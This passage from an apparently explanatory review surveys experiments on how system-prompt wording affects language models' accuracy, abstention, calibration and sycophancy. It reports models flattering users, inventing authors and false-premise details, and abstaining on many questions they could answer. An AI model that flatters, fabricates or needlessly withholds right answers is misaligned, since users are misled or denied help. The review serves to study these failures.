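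This may be partly because the team ran the models at temperature 0, at which a model nearly always picks its most likely next word. If two answers are almost equally likely, a trivial change in wording can tip the model toward one of them in most of the 100 attempts. Someone who tests a new line in a prompt on five questions could easily see a large improvement that would disappear across 200 questions.

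A plain formatting instruction had a more consistent effect than courtesy. Removing the line that specified how to write the final answer reduced the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly all 100 times by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini's by 12.1 points. The share answered correctly in most attempts hardly changed, so the line mainly made correct answers more consistent. In a footnote, Meincke and colleagues report that they found no evidence that removing the "very intelligent assistant" system prompt noticeably affected average performance.

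Emotional wording produces similarly small changes. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured GPT-4o mini's accuracy on factual questions when expressions of joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity were added to the user's prompt. The largest change was a rise from 91% to 93%, with encouragement written by people. Anger lowered accuracy by about a tenth of a percent. The study tested one model, which also wrote most of the emotional expressions, and included no significance tests, so even the two-point gain may be noise.

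Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, found much larger effects from a single word. They added a polite, random or insulting word to the end of 900 questions and made seven models answer with one token, the short fragment of text that a model produces at each step. A random word such as "banana" lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59.1% to 45.9% and GPT-5-nano's from 64.7% to 60.3%. The strongest profanity lowered them to 46.9% and 62.0%. Since "banana" lowered accuracy at least as much as swearing in these two models, rudeness can't fully explain the drop. When the models could answer freely, the effects shrank and most were no longer statistically significant. The one-token limit gives a model no room to discount the stray word before answering, and few deployed assistants work under such a limit.

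### Thinking step by step

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to reason before it answers. Unlike flattering or threatening the model, this changes the text it produces before the answer, and each intermediate step becomes part of the input for the next.

Telling a model to think step by step helps less now that developers train models to reason without being asked. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that the instruction generally gave models without built-in reasoning a small average gain, but made their answers more variable and sometimes caused errors on questions they would otherwise have got right. Reasoning models gained little or nothing, and took 20% to 80% longer to answer, according to Wharton Generative AI Labs.

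### Searching for a better system prompt

All these experiments test lines that people thought of. A computer search can try far more combinations, and Zhang, Ergen and colleagues (2026), in *SPRIG*, built one for system prompts. It is a genetic algorithm, a method that repeatedly varies a population of candidates and keeps the best. It works as follows:

1. The team collected 300 lines from earlier work and sorted them into nine categories, including roles, styles, emotional appeals, safety rules and step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o then wrote more, until each category had 1,000.
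2. Testing every candidate prompt on every benchmark would take too long. The team therefore combined lines at random into 10,000 prompts, scored these on the benchmarks, and trained a small model to predict which of two prompts would score higher. Its rankings of new prompts had an average correlation of 0.59 with the real ones.
3. In each round, the small model ranks the current prompts and the program discards the worse half.
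4. The program makes new prompts from the top tenth. It adds, rewords, swaps, deletes or merges lines, or mixes two prompts, until the population is back to its full size of 9,000.
5. It tests 100 of the resulting prompts on 42 real benchmarks, uses the scores to train the small model further, and returns to step 3.

After 25 rounds, the team kept the prompt with the highest accuracy on a separate set of validation questions. They ran one search each for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested the selected prompts on new questions from the same 42 benchmarks. The score is an average of accuracy and similar measures, from 0 to 1.

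| Instructions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Empty system prompt, simple task description | 0.523 |
| "Let's think step by step" in the system prompt | 0.597 |
| System prompt found by SPRIG | 0.629 |
| Task instructions optimized separately for each benchmark | 0.654 |
| SPRIG's system prompt plus optimized task instructions | 0.671 |

The strongest evidence that a general system prompt can raise accuracy comes from a single prompt, found by search, that improved scores by 10.6 points across 42 benchmarks. This was most of the gain from optimizing a separate instruction for each task, but the line "Let's think step by step" accounts for 7.4 of those points. The search tended to keep two or three lines about reasoning and about as many on how to approach a question, such as rephrasing it first. It chose lines assigning the model a role far less often than random selection would. Scores improved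 most in mathematics and reasoning and least on knowledge questions, which fits the view that a prompt can change how a model works through a problem but can't supply facts the model lacks.

The gains also depended on the model. According to the paper's abstract, the prompts generalize across model families and sizes, but the detailed results are weaker. A prompt optimized for one model improved another of similar size, but much less than it improved the original. On versions with 70 billion parameters or more, prompts found with the small models produced no significant gain by themselves, and combining the system prompt with task instructions produced a gain of 1.6%. The prompts transferred better to other languages, with significant gains on four of five multilingual benchmarks. An operator who switches to a new model therefore can't count on a carefully tuned prompt keeping its advantage.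 Newer models already reason at length by default, so the kind of line that helped most in SPRIG would probably help them less.

A prompt search also selects prompts only by their score. The starting lines included "If you are unsure, say 'I don't know'", but a model that follows this line can lose points on benchmarks that credit only right answers, because it gives up the chance of guessing correctly.

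### More detailed rules

Another common approach is to add rules until the prompt covers every foreseeable problem. Computer code is a good place to test it, because running the code shows whether it works. Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, wrote five system prompts, each of which kept the rules of the one before and added another:

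- a bare request to generate working code from a description
- a rule to follow the specified inputs and outputs exactly
- a rule to handle invalid inputs and runtime errors
- a rule to think step by step in private before writing
- a rule to handle enough unusual cases to pass all potential tests

The experiments tested system prompts with increasing numbers of rules on gpt-oss-20b and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, in Python and Java. They also varied whether the prompt included worked examples and how the model sampled its answers, which gave 360 configurations. More detailed prompts improved correctness in some configurations and reduced it in others, and Java results were considerably more sensitive to the system prompt than Python results. Worked examples, a standard aid, sometimes lowered the scores of the larger Qwen models. A rule that helps with one language or model may lower correctness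 with another, so each addition needs its own test.

Among 2026 models, the effect of the prompt again depends on the model. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) had models judge ambiguous cases as true or false. The table shows their accuracy with a basic prompt and with shorter and longer versions that added context.

| Model | Basic | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.8% | 67.0% | 71.3% |
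| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 56.4% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.6% | 75.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 33.0% | 29.8% | 38.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.4% | 67.0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.6% | 63.8% | 67.0% |

With only about 94 cases, one percentage point is roughly one case, so the smaller differences mean little. The changes in individual verdicts are more informative. The long prompt reversed about 19 of GPT-5.5's verdicts, all from true to false, and its errors fell from 38 to 31, so about 13 of the reversals must have been corrections and about 6 new mistakes. GPT-5.5 had been too lenient, and the prompt made it stricter. DeepSeek V4 Pro made the fewest errors of these models with the basic prompt. Its verdicts also changed mostly from true to false with the long prompt, but its errors rose from 22 to 32.

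In both models, the long prompt mainly changed how readily they answered "false". *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which compared 72 system prompts with no system prompt, describes a similar pattern in safety decisions. A prompt that makes a model more likely to give one answer improves accuracy only if the model was giving that answer too rarely.

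### Forecasting

Forecasting is a harder test than recalling facts, because a model can't have memorized the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. A second study added longer combined prompts, prompts from outside sources, and the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini.

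Most prompts made a negligible difference. Mentioning base rates (how often similar events have happened before) helped slightly. Encouraging the models to use Bayesian reasoning, which means starting from a prior probability and adjusting it for each piece of evidence, strongly reduced accuracy. Human forecasters value both methods, so advice that helps people may make models less accurate. The Bayesian prompt may have done worse because the model has to make up a series of numbers, and errors in them can multiply, while using a base rate requires only one relevant fact.

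### Being brief

Operators often ask for short answers to save money and time. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects accuracy using *Phare*, a benchmark in English, French and Spanish from the AI testing company Giskard. They gave 17 models either neutral system prompts, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", or ones that asked for brevity, such as "Answer the question briefly." GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers by majority vote.

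The loss appeared on questions built on false information, some of it from satirical websites. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. In the paper's example of a bad answer, a model gave Italy as the country and described a confidential agreement between the two governments. Concise prompts significantly reduced resistance to such misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, resistance fell considerably in Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini, among others, but remained largely stable in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

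Giskard's explanation, given in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), is that rejecting a false premise takes more words than accepting it, since the model has to identify the error and explain it. This is plausible, but the experiment compared only neutral and concise prompts, so it did not isolate the cause. If the explanation is right, an operator could ask for brevity except when the model needs to correct a mistake in the question.

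This is one of the few cases where an ordinary line in a real system prompt clearly affects truthfulness. The tested models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer models are not necessarily more robust. *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, Giskard's account of a later round, reports that newer models did not consistently do better on hallucination.

### Facts that no wording retrieves

The theory of pretraining errors predicts that models are least reliable on facts that rarely appear in their training data. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, tested this by giving GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asking who wrote them. They estimated how often each paper appears in training data from its citation count, after checking that more-cited papers appear more often in two large public collections of training text.

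The team's error rate counts both invented and missing authors. For papers with at most two citations, the rate exceeded 98% in all three models. For the most-cited papers, it fell to about 36% in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. After adjustment for field, year, title length and number of authors, the odds of an error fell by about a third with each doubling of citations.

Zhong and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-R1 emotional and authoritative versions of the prompt for 1,004 of the papers. The correlation between citations and errors was −0.450 with the original prompt and −0.474 with each of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither version especially helped with obscure papers, which tended to have more errors. The wording could still have changed the overall error rate, since that can change while the correlation stays the same. The prompt also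 required a list of names and gave the model no way to abstain, so an assistant that is free to decline might invent fewer authors.

### Multiple-choice scores and open-ended advice

Zhong and colleagues also turned their task into a multiple-choice test. GPT-4o had to pick a paper's correct author list over three wrong lists of the same length from the same field. Even for papers with at most two citations, whose authors it almost never named unaided, it chose correctly 79% of the time after correction for guessing. Its score fell when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, but stayed far above chance. Because the model could often recognize authors it could not name, a multiple-choice test can greatly overstate how accurate its answers will be when a user asks the same question directly.

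Most of the evidence against expert roles comes from multiple-choice tests. These work well for checking whether a line such as "You are a physics expert" helps a model choose the right option, because the answer key is fixed and scores do not depend on a judge's taste. On that narrow question, the results are fairly consistent. But someone who asks for advice does not supply a list of options. The assistant has to decide what information is missing, which facts to include, whether the question makes sense and whether to answer at all. The harm from telling a model to "answer briefly" would be hard to detect on GPQA Diamond, where every question has a correct option and the model never has to reject a false premise.

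Open-ended tests come closer to this situation, but a person or a model has to grade them. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher MT-Bench science scores to structured formatting that suited the grading model, since the persona added no new facts. In the same study, expert personas lowered accuracy on multiple-choice science questions in most of the models. A persona can therefore make advice look more expert to a grader, and perhaps to a user, while lowering the model's factual accuracy.

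## Benchmark experiments on confidence and on saying "I don't know"

When an experiment allows a model to abstain, the wording of the prompt often has a very large effect on how many questions the model answers. The same model may answer nearly all of them under one prompt and a quarter under another. It has been much harder to get a model to decline the right questions, and to decline about as many as is warranted by how serious a mistake would be.

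### Three prompts on the same questions

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, compared prompts on PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. Every question has a checkable answer. One of their models was GPT-5 mini, with its reasoning effort set to the minimum, and they gave it three kinds of prompt:

- No instruction: the question and a format for the answer.
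- Plain permission: the same, plus a line telling the model to say "I don't know" if it truly doesn't know. This evidently stood in the user message.
- I-CALM: a system message with five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, and a user message that states payoffs and asks for a confidence figure between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4.

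The table shows their results as points per 1,000 questions. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and an abstention earns nothing. The scores come from unrounded counts.

| Prompt | Coverage | False-answer rate | Right | Wrong | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 97.0% | 53.3% | 453 | 517 | 453 | −64 | −1,098 |
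| Plain permission | 29.0% | 22.0% | 226 | 64 | 226 | 162 | 35 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 364 | 200 | 364 | 164 | −237 |

The best prompt depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is less than about 0.3 points, the bare question scores best. I-CALM is best from there up to a penalty of about 1, where it ties with plain permission, and plain permission is best up to about 3.5. Above that, an assistant that never answered these questions would score higher than one using any of these prompts.

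I-CALM also falls short under its own scoring. Abstaining scores 0.4 points, so answering is the better choice only when the model is more than 70% likely to be right, but just 64.5% of the answers it gave were right. The model scored about 338 points per 1,000 questions. It would have scored 400 by saying "I don't know" every time, and the answers it gave under plain permission would have scored 446.

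The drawback of plain permission was that the model also withheld many right answers. Zong and colleagues could check this because the model had to give its best guess after each abstention. Under plain permission, it withheld 88% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones. Under I-CALM, it withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones.

The same words had different effects on other models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite behaved almost identically under both instructions, answering about 70% of the questions and getting about 32% of those wrong. With the plain permission, Llama-3-8B's coverage fell from 96.3% to 0.2%, or roughly 30 of 14,267 questions. With I-CALM it answered 44.7%, and just over half of those answers were wrong. An operator who tested the plain permission on Gemini and then switched to the Llama model would have an assistant that declined almost everything.

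The instructions helped less on harder questions. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the SimpleQA benchmark, GPT-5 mini got 87.3% of questions wrong when it answered all of them. Under I-CALM it declined about a quarter of the questions, but 87.1% of its remaining answers were wrong. Plain permission to abstain cut the share of questions it answered to 15.7%, and 82.2% of those answers were wrong. Abstaining more hardly helped because the model was poor at telling which of its answers were right.

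GPT-5 mini answered every SimpleQA Verified question when given no instruction, which is surprising because Kalai and colleagues found that it left 63% of SimpleQA unanswered under similar conditions. Zong and colleagues probably did test GPT-5 mini, although their appendix lists the model's access name as "gpt-5.5", because its accuracy of 12.7% is close to the 16.0% in the other study. More likely explanations for the difference are the minimal reasoning effort and the required format, which told the model to begin its reply with "Answer:". If the format was responsible, a routine line about layout can suppress abstention as effectively as an instruction to guess.

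All these questions have answers that the model might or might not know. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses questions that have no answer, so the correct response is to decline. Zong and colleagues cite it as evidence that system-level prompts can substantially change how often models abstain on such questions too.

### Which parts of the prompt mattered

To find out what each part of I-CALM contributed for GPT-5 mini, Zong and colleagues removed one at a time.

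| Prompt | Coverage | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% |
| Without the payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| Without the principles | 68% | 42% |
| Without the confidence figure | 25% | 26% |

When the prompt didn't ask for a confidence figure, the payoffs and principles led the model to decline three-quarters of the questions. Adding that request more than doubled the number it answered.

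The five principles made up the whole system message, so the third row shows what a system prompt of very general advice can do. Per 1,000 questions, adding the principles removed about 88 wrong answers and 37 right ones. About 70% of the removed answers were therefore wrong, compared with about 42% if answers had been removed at random, so the principles made abstention better targeted as well as more frequent. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, the principles raise the total score whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.4 points. They did not make the model more knowledgeable. When its best guesses after abstentions are counted, it was wrong on 55.5% of all questions without the principles and 55.0% with them.

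The size of the payoffs, by contrast, had little effect. Zong and colleagues varied the points for abstaining and kept the other payoffs at +1 and −1. The second column below shows the confidence threshold that each set of payoffs implies.

| Points for abstaining | Answering pays only above | Coverage without principles | Coverage with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 50% | 84.8% | not tested |
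| 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 58.9% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% | 56.4% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 60.5% |

Mentioning any reward for abstaining reduced coverage by 16 percentage points. Quadrupling the reward then reduced it by another 4 points in prompts without the principles, and left it slightly higher in prompts with them. GPT-4o mini's coverage also changed little. Even extreme values had little effect. In prompts without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 moved GPT-5 mini's false-answer rate only from 41.8% to 42.5%. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, abstaining always scored higher than answering, yet the model still gave about two-thirds of the right answers it had.

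### Whether models follow a stated threshold

GPT-5 mini's behavior in these tests suggests that a model may respond to the mention of a reward without working out what the numbers imply. Four research groups have tested this more directly by varying a stated threshold or penalty and checking whether the model's abstention changes with it.

The most favorable results come from frontier models. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. They appended the scoring rule to each question in the user message and used thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, corresponding to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. Abstention almost always rose with the threshold. The table gives average points per question at a penalty of 1, first for prompts that did not state this penalty and then for prompts that did.

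| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the rule improved all four models' scores. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. They declined more questions when told the rule, but still too few, because they were too confident in the answers they gave. Newer models have since replaced these four, and the experiment does not show whether the newer ones decline as often as they should.

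Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found almost no change. Their test, RiskEval, is the most direct evidence here because it put the scoring rule in the system prompt, where an operator would state it. The prompt described the model as a careful expert test-taker, stated the points for right answers, wrong answers and "ABSTAIN", and asked for its best answer and its confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. The ten models included GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard set of expert questions), GPQA Diamond and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

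The models continued to answer nearly everything, even at penalties where one mistake cancelled the gain from dozens of right answers. Their stated confidence also barely changed with the penalty, correctly, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But they failed to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 68% at penalties of 10 or more, where answering raises the expected score only if confidence is above 91%. Its choice to answer or abstain was consistent with its stated confidence in 0.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues then added a line telling the models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if it was too low, but abstention rates hardly changed.

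In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) show that at least some models, with some prompts, use their confidence when they decide whether to answer. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, and recorded how much probability the model gave its chosen option. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second far better than the difficulty or subject of the question did.

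To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They averaged its activations over 25 questions it had answered with high confidence, subtracted the average for 25 it had answered with low confidence, and added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without any change, 66.5% when they lowered its confidence the most, and 7.0% when they raised it the most. Most of the effect came from shifting confidence between the answers and the option to abstain.

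But a model can act on its confidence and still abstain badly. As the share of questions that Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If its confidence had been a good guide to correctness, it would have been much more accurate when it answered only a third of the questions. GPT-4o abstained too much when Kumaran and colleagues gave it the fifth option and advised it that it was better to be "safe than sorry". Per 1,000 questions, it went from 637 right and 363 wrong to 300 right and 134 wrong, so it gave up more right answers than wrong ones. If a right answer earned one point and an abstention earned none, this would raise its score only if a wrong answer lost more than about 1.5 points. The prompt had also warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

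Kumaran and colleagues then told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it abstained far too often at low thresholds. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, even a random guess is right 25% of the time, so a model that followed the rule would never have abstained at that threshold. GPT-4o may have abstained so often because the prompt described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which sounds more useful than not answering.

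### Naming the option to abstain

A scoring rule both sets a threshold and reminds the model that it can abstain. Moon's experiment separates these two effects. It covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of their training, and a further group of models with up to 32 billion. The prompts followed the template of Kalai and colleagues, and half also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

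At a threshold of 75%, that line raised average abstention across the 12 versions from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by 0.8 points. Without it, the same change reduced abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at a higher threshold. The table shows the share of questions each model declined.

| Model | Rule only, 50% threshold | Rule only, 90% threshold | Rule and "I abstain" line, 50% | Rule and "I abstain" line, 90% |
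|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 small versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |

Changes in wording affected abstention more than the value of the threshold did. Abstention jumped to 91% under the original rule with a 75% threshold, but two paraphrases of the rule at the same threshold produced rates of 35% and 10%. A general permission to abstain, with no threshold, produced 55%. Testing only the 75% threshold might therefore give the false impression that the models were following it.

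The models' accuracy suggests that a flat line near 92% was not correct behavior. It could be correct if the models were less than 50% sure of almost every answer, but when Moon forced them to answer, they were right on 35% to 61% of the questions, depending on the version, so many answers were worth giving at a 50% threshold. Moon also looked for decisions that no fixed set of beliefs could explain, such as declining a question at a 50% threshold and then answering it at 90%. Without the "I abstain" line, these occurred on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for one version.

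The models might fail because they don't know how likely they are to be right, or because they don't compare that probability with the threshold. Moon therefore supplied the probability in a prompt that also showed the model its own answer, stated the rule and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. On Moon's measure of response to the threshold, a model that follows the rule exactly scores 1 and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 small versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31, so both could partly apply a threshold when given the probability. As the table shows, they barely did so on questions where they had to judge the probability themselves.

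### Why the results differ

Model size or general ability explains part of the disagreement. On SimpleQA Verified, using Kalai and colleagues' wording, none of Moon's four finished small models abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%, while the frontier models did. Since the wording was the same, the difference probably lies in the models. Increasing model size to 32 billion parameters did not close the gap.

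Model size can't explain the whole pattern. A DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters adjusted its abstention to the threshold in Kumaran and colleagues' test, but the closely related DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly did so in RiskEval. The prompts were different. Kumaran and colleagues told the model to choose an answer, privately rate the chance that it was right, compare this with the threshold, and then answer or abstain. RiskEval stated only the points, left the model to work out the threshold, and asked for its "best answer", which may have encouraged it to answer regardless. Working out the threshold is probably not the main obstacle for frontier models, because Kalai and colleagues saw similar performance in a small test that stated penalties instead of a reward for abstaining.

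The effect of wording is clearest in Gemma 3 27B. Given the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time at every threshold up to about 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%. They used the most effective one in the main experiment. Gemma could therefore follow a threshold, but a developer who tried only one reasonable wording might have concluded that it couldn't.

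The rule's placement may also matter. RiskEval was the only one of these four tests that clearly put the whole rule in the system prompt, and it produced the weakest response. But it also used different models, questions and wording, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of placement. Until someone tests the same rule both in the system prompt and next to the question, the encouraging results for frontier models apply most securely to rules placed next to the question.

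### Asking for a confidence figure

An operator could ask the assistant to say how sure it is and leave the decision to the user. The wording of this request has made little difference in tests that varied it systematically. Zong and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for its confidence on PopQA questions, using four phrasings and four scales, from 0–1 to percentages. The model got about 62% of the questions wrong, and its expected calibration error stayed at about 0.4 across all phrasings and scales.

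They also tested GPT-4o mini on 7,870 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, with five versions of a prompt that asked it to reason first and then state its confidence truthfully. The calibration error depended far more on the subject than on the prompt's phrasing. It was 0.12 to 0.14 in biology, 0.44 to 0.47 in law and 0.47 to 0.49 in engineering. In law and engineering, the model was wrong about 60% of the time but still stated high confidence.

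RiskEval shows that the same system prompt can produce well-calibrated confidence figures on one test and badly calibrated ones on another. These are the expected calibration errors, averaged over all the penalties.

| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
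| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.83 |

GPT-5-mini's average confidence fell from 98% to 86% to 69% as the questions got harder, but its accuracy fell much faster. A developer who checked calibration only on ordinary questions would overestimate how well calibrated the assistant is on hard questions, where users most need a warning.

More elaborate prompts have improved calibration somewhat. Compared with a plain request for confidence, I-CALM lowered the calibration error on PopQA from 0.17 to 0.10 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.39 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 0.53 to 0.45 for Llama-3-8B. The Brier score improved for all three models. Most of GPT-5 mini's gain came from the payoffs, and the principles in the system message added little. Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the prompt. With identical payoffs and no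 principles, the error was 0.35 for GPT-4o mini and 0.12 for GPT-5 mini.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If models give usable confidence estimates but don't act on them, software can filter their answers. The model answers every question and gives its confidence, and the software shows the user only the answers whose confidence is above a threshold. The software applies the threshold exactly, so raising it can never let more answers through.

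For GPT-5 mini, this simple approach beat the full I-CALM prompt. Zong and colleagues ranked the model's answers by stated confidence and kept the same number from the top as the model had given under I-CALM. The false-answer rate was 32.3%, against 35.5% for I-CALM. With 1 point lost for each wrong answer, the simple approach scored about 200 points per 1,000 questions, against 164 for I-CALM. At the same coverage, I-CALM did slightly better for Gemini and 5.6 percentage points better for Llama. Llama's confidence figures ranked its answers poorly, which limits how well a cut-off can work.

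Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence after the fact. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models, many by a wide margin, but every score remained below zero. The models were so overconfident on these questions that many wrong answers still passed a threshold of 91% or higher, and declining every question would have scored better. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano understated its confidence, so the threshold blocked right answers and slightly lowered its score.

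Correcting the confidence figures against questions with known answers can reduce these failures. Moon did this for the 12 small model versions, using the probability that each model gave to "correct" when asked to check its own answer. With the corrected figures and a threshold of 50%, the program let through 46% of answers, and 71% of those were right. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, the models answered only 7% of questions, and 82% of those answers were right. With 1 point for a right answer and 0.5 for an abstention, the external threshold averaged 0.59 points per question and the prompt averaged 0.53. Perfect knowledge of which answers were right would have given 0.74. At a threshold of 75%, the two methods did not clearly differ.

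The correction depends on practice questions that resemble the ones the program will later face. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA's more obscure ones, the program let through 29% of answers at a 75% threshold and scored worse than if it had declined every question. A company that tunes its threshold on common customer questions could have the same problem with rare ones. Zong and colleagues describe a stricter version that uses labelled questions to choose a cut-off with a statistical guarantee on the false-answer rate, but the guarantee also depends on later questions resembling the labelled ones.

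Checking whether a model's answers are consistent avoids the need for confidence figures. Kalai and colleagues had each frontier model answer twice and then judge whether the two answers were consistent. The program returned the first answer if they were and "I don't know" if they weren't. With the penalty of 1 stated in the prompt, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55, with smaller gains for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also helped at the higher penalties. The method requires three calls to the model for every question and can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently.

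### Training for calibration

A developer with access to the weights can try to train the behavior in, but some ordinary training makes models more overconfident. Moon found that training the small models on human or automated preferences between answers raised their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by an average of 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards removed most of the difference, which suggests that the models' probabilities had become too extreme but the models could still tell better answers from worse ones.

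Moon then trained OLMo 3 7B to follow the scoring rule, using examples in which it should answer or abstain according to its corrected confidence at thresholds of 50% and 90%. On new questions, it answered 31% at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a threshold not used in training, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" brought this back up to more than 93%. A business that deployed this model and later asked for short replies in its system prompt would unknowingly undo the training.

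A version that Moon trained on four thresholds behaved more sensibly, answering 64% of questions at the 30% threshold, 27% at the 50% threshold and 5% at the 75% threshold. At 75%, it still did no better than if it had always abstained, and the request to be brief still made it answer almost every question.

Training the stated confidence directly also failed on OLMo. In two of three attempts, the model learned to state 29% confidence in about 99% or more of its answers. Its Brier score improved because 29% was closer to its actual accuracy than its earlier near-certainty, but the figure no longer helped identify which answers to trust. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At 75%, applying a threshold to the trained confidence scored higher than always abstaining, as did training Qwen to decide for itself whether to answer. Moon ran each of these Qwen tests only once. Moon also cites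 earlier work in which models trained for a single penalty outperformed an external threshold when that penalty was high. Training can therefore teach a model to abstain under a fixed penalty for errors, but there is less evidence that it can teach a small model to adjust when the system prompt changes the penalty.

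## Experiments on agreement with users, safety instructions and long conversations

In most of the experiments so far, nobody disputed the model's answer. Users of a real assistant state beliefs as facts, ask for help with things that could hurt people, and may continue one conversation for hours. A system prompt can greatly change how often a model agrees or refuses in these situations, but much of the change often occurs in cases where the model was right to agree or help.

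### Telling a model not to flatter

Sycophancy means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of truth. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight Gemini models from three generations between October 2025 and January 2026, using 350 prompts that invited flattery or false agreement. Each model ran under three conditions: no safety instruction, a short system prompt and a long one. The short prompt told the model to put truth above agreement and to challenge false premises. The long one required it to write out a check of the user's claims before every reply. A judge model scored the replies from 1 (no sycophancy) to 5 (enthusiastic validation).

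The average score fell from 2.21 without an instruction to 1.16 with the short prompt and 1.42 with the long one. The short prompt did better in seven of the eight models. When users demanded praise for their intellect or abilities, the short prompt lowered the score from 3.27 to 1.28.

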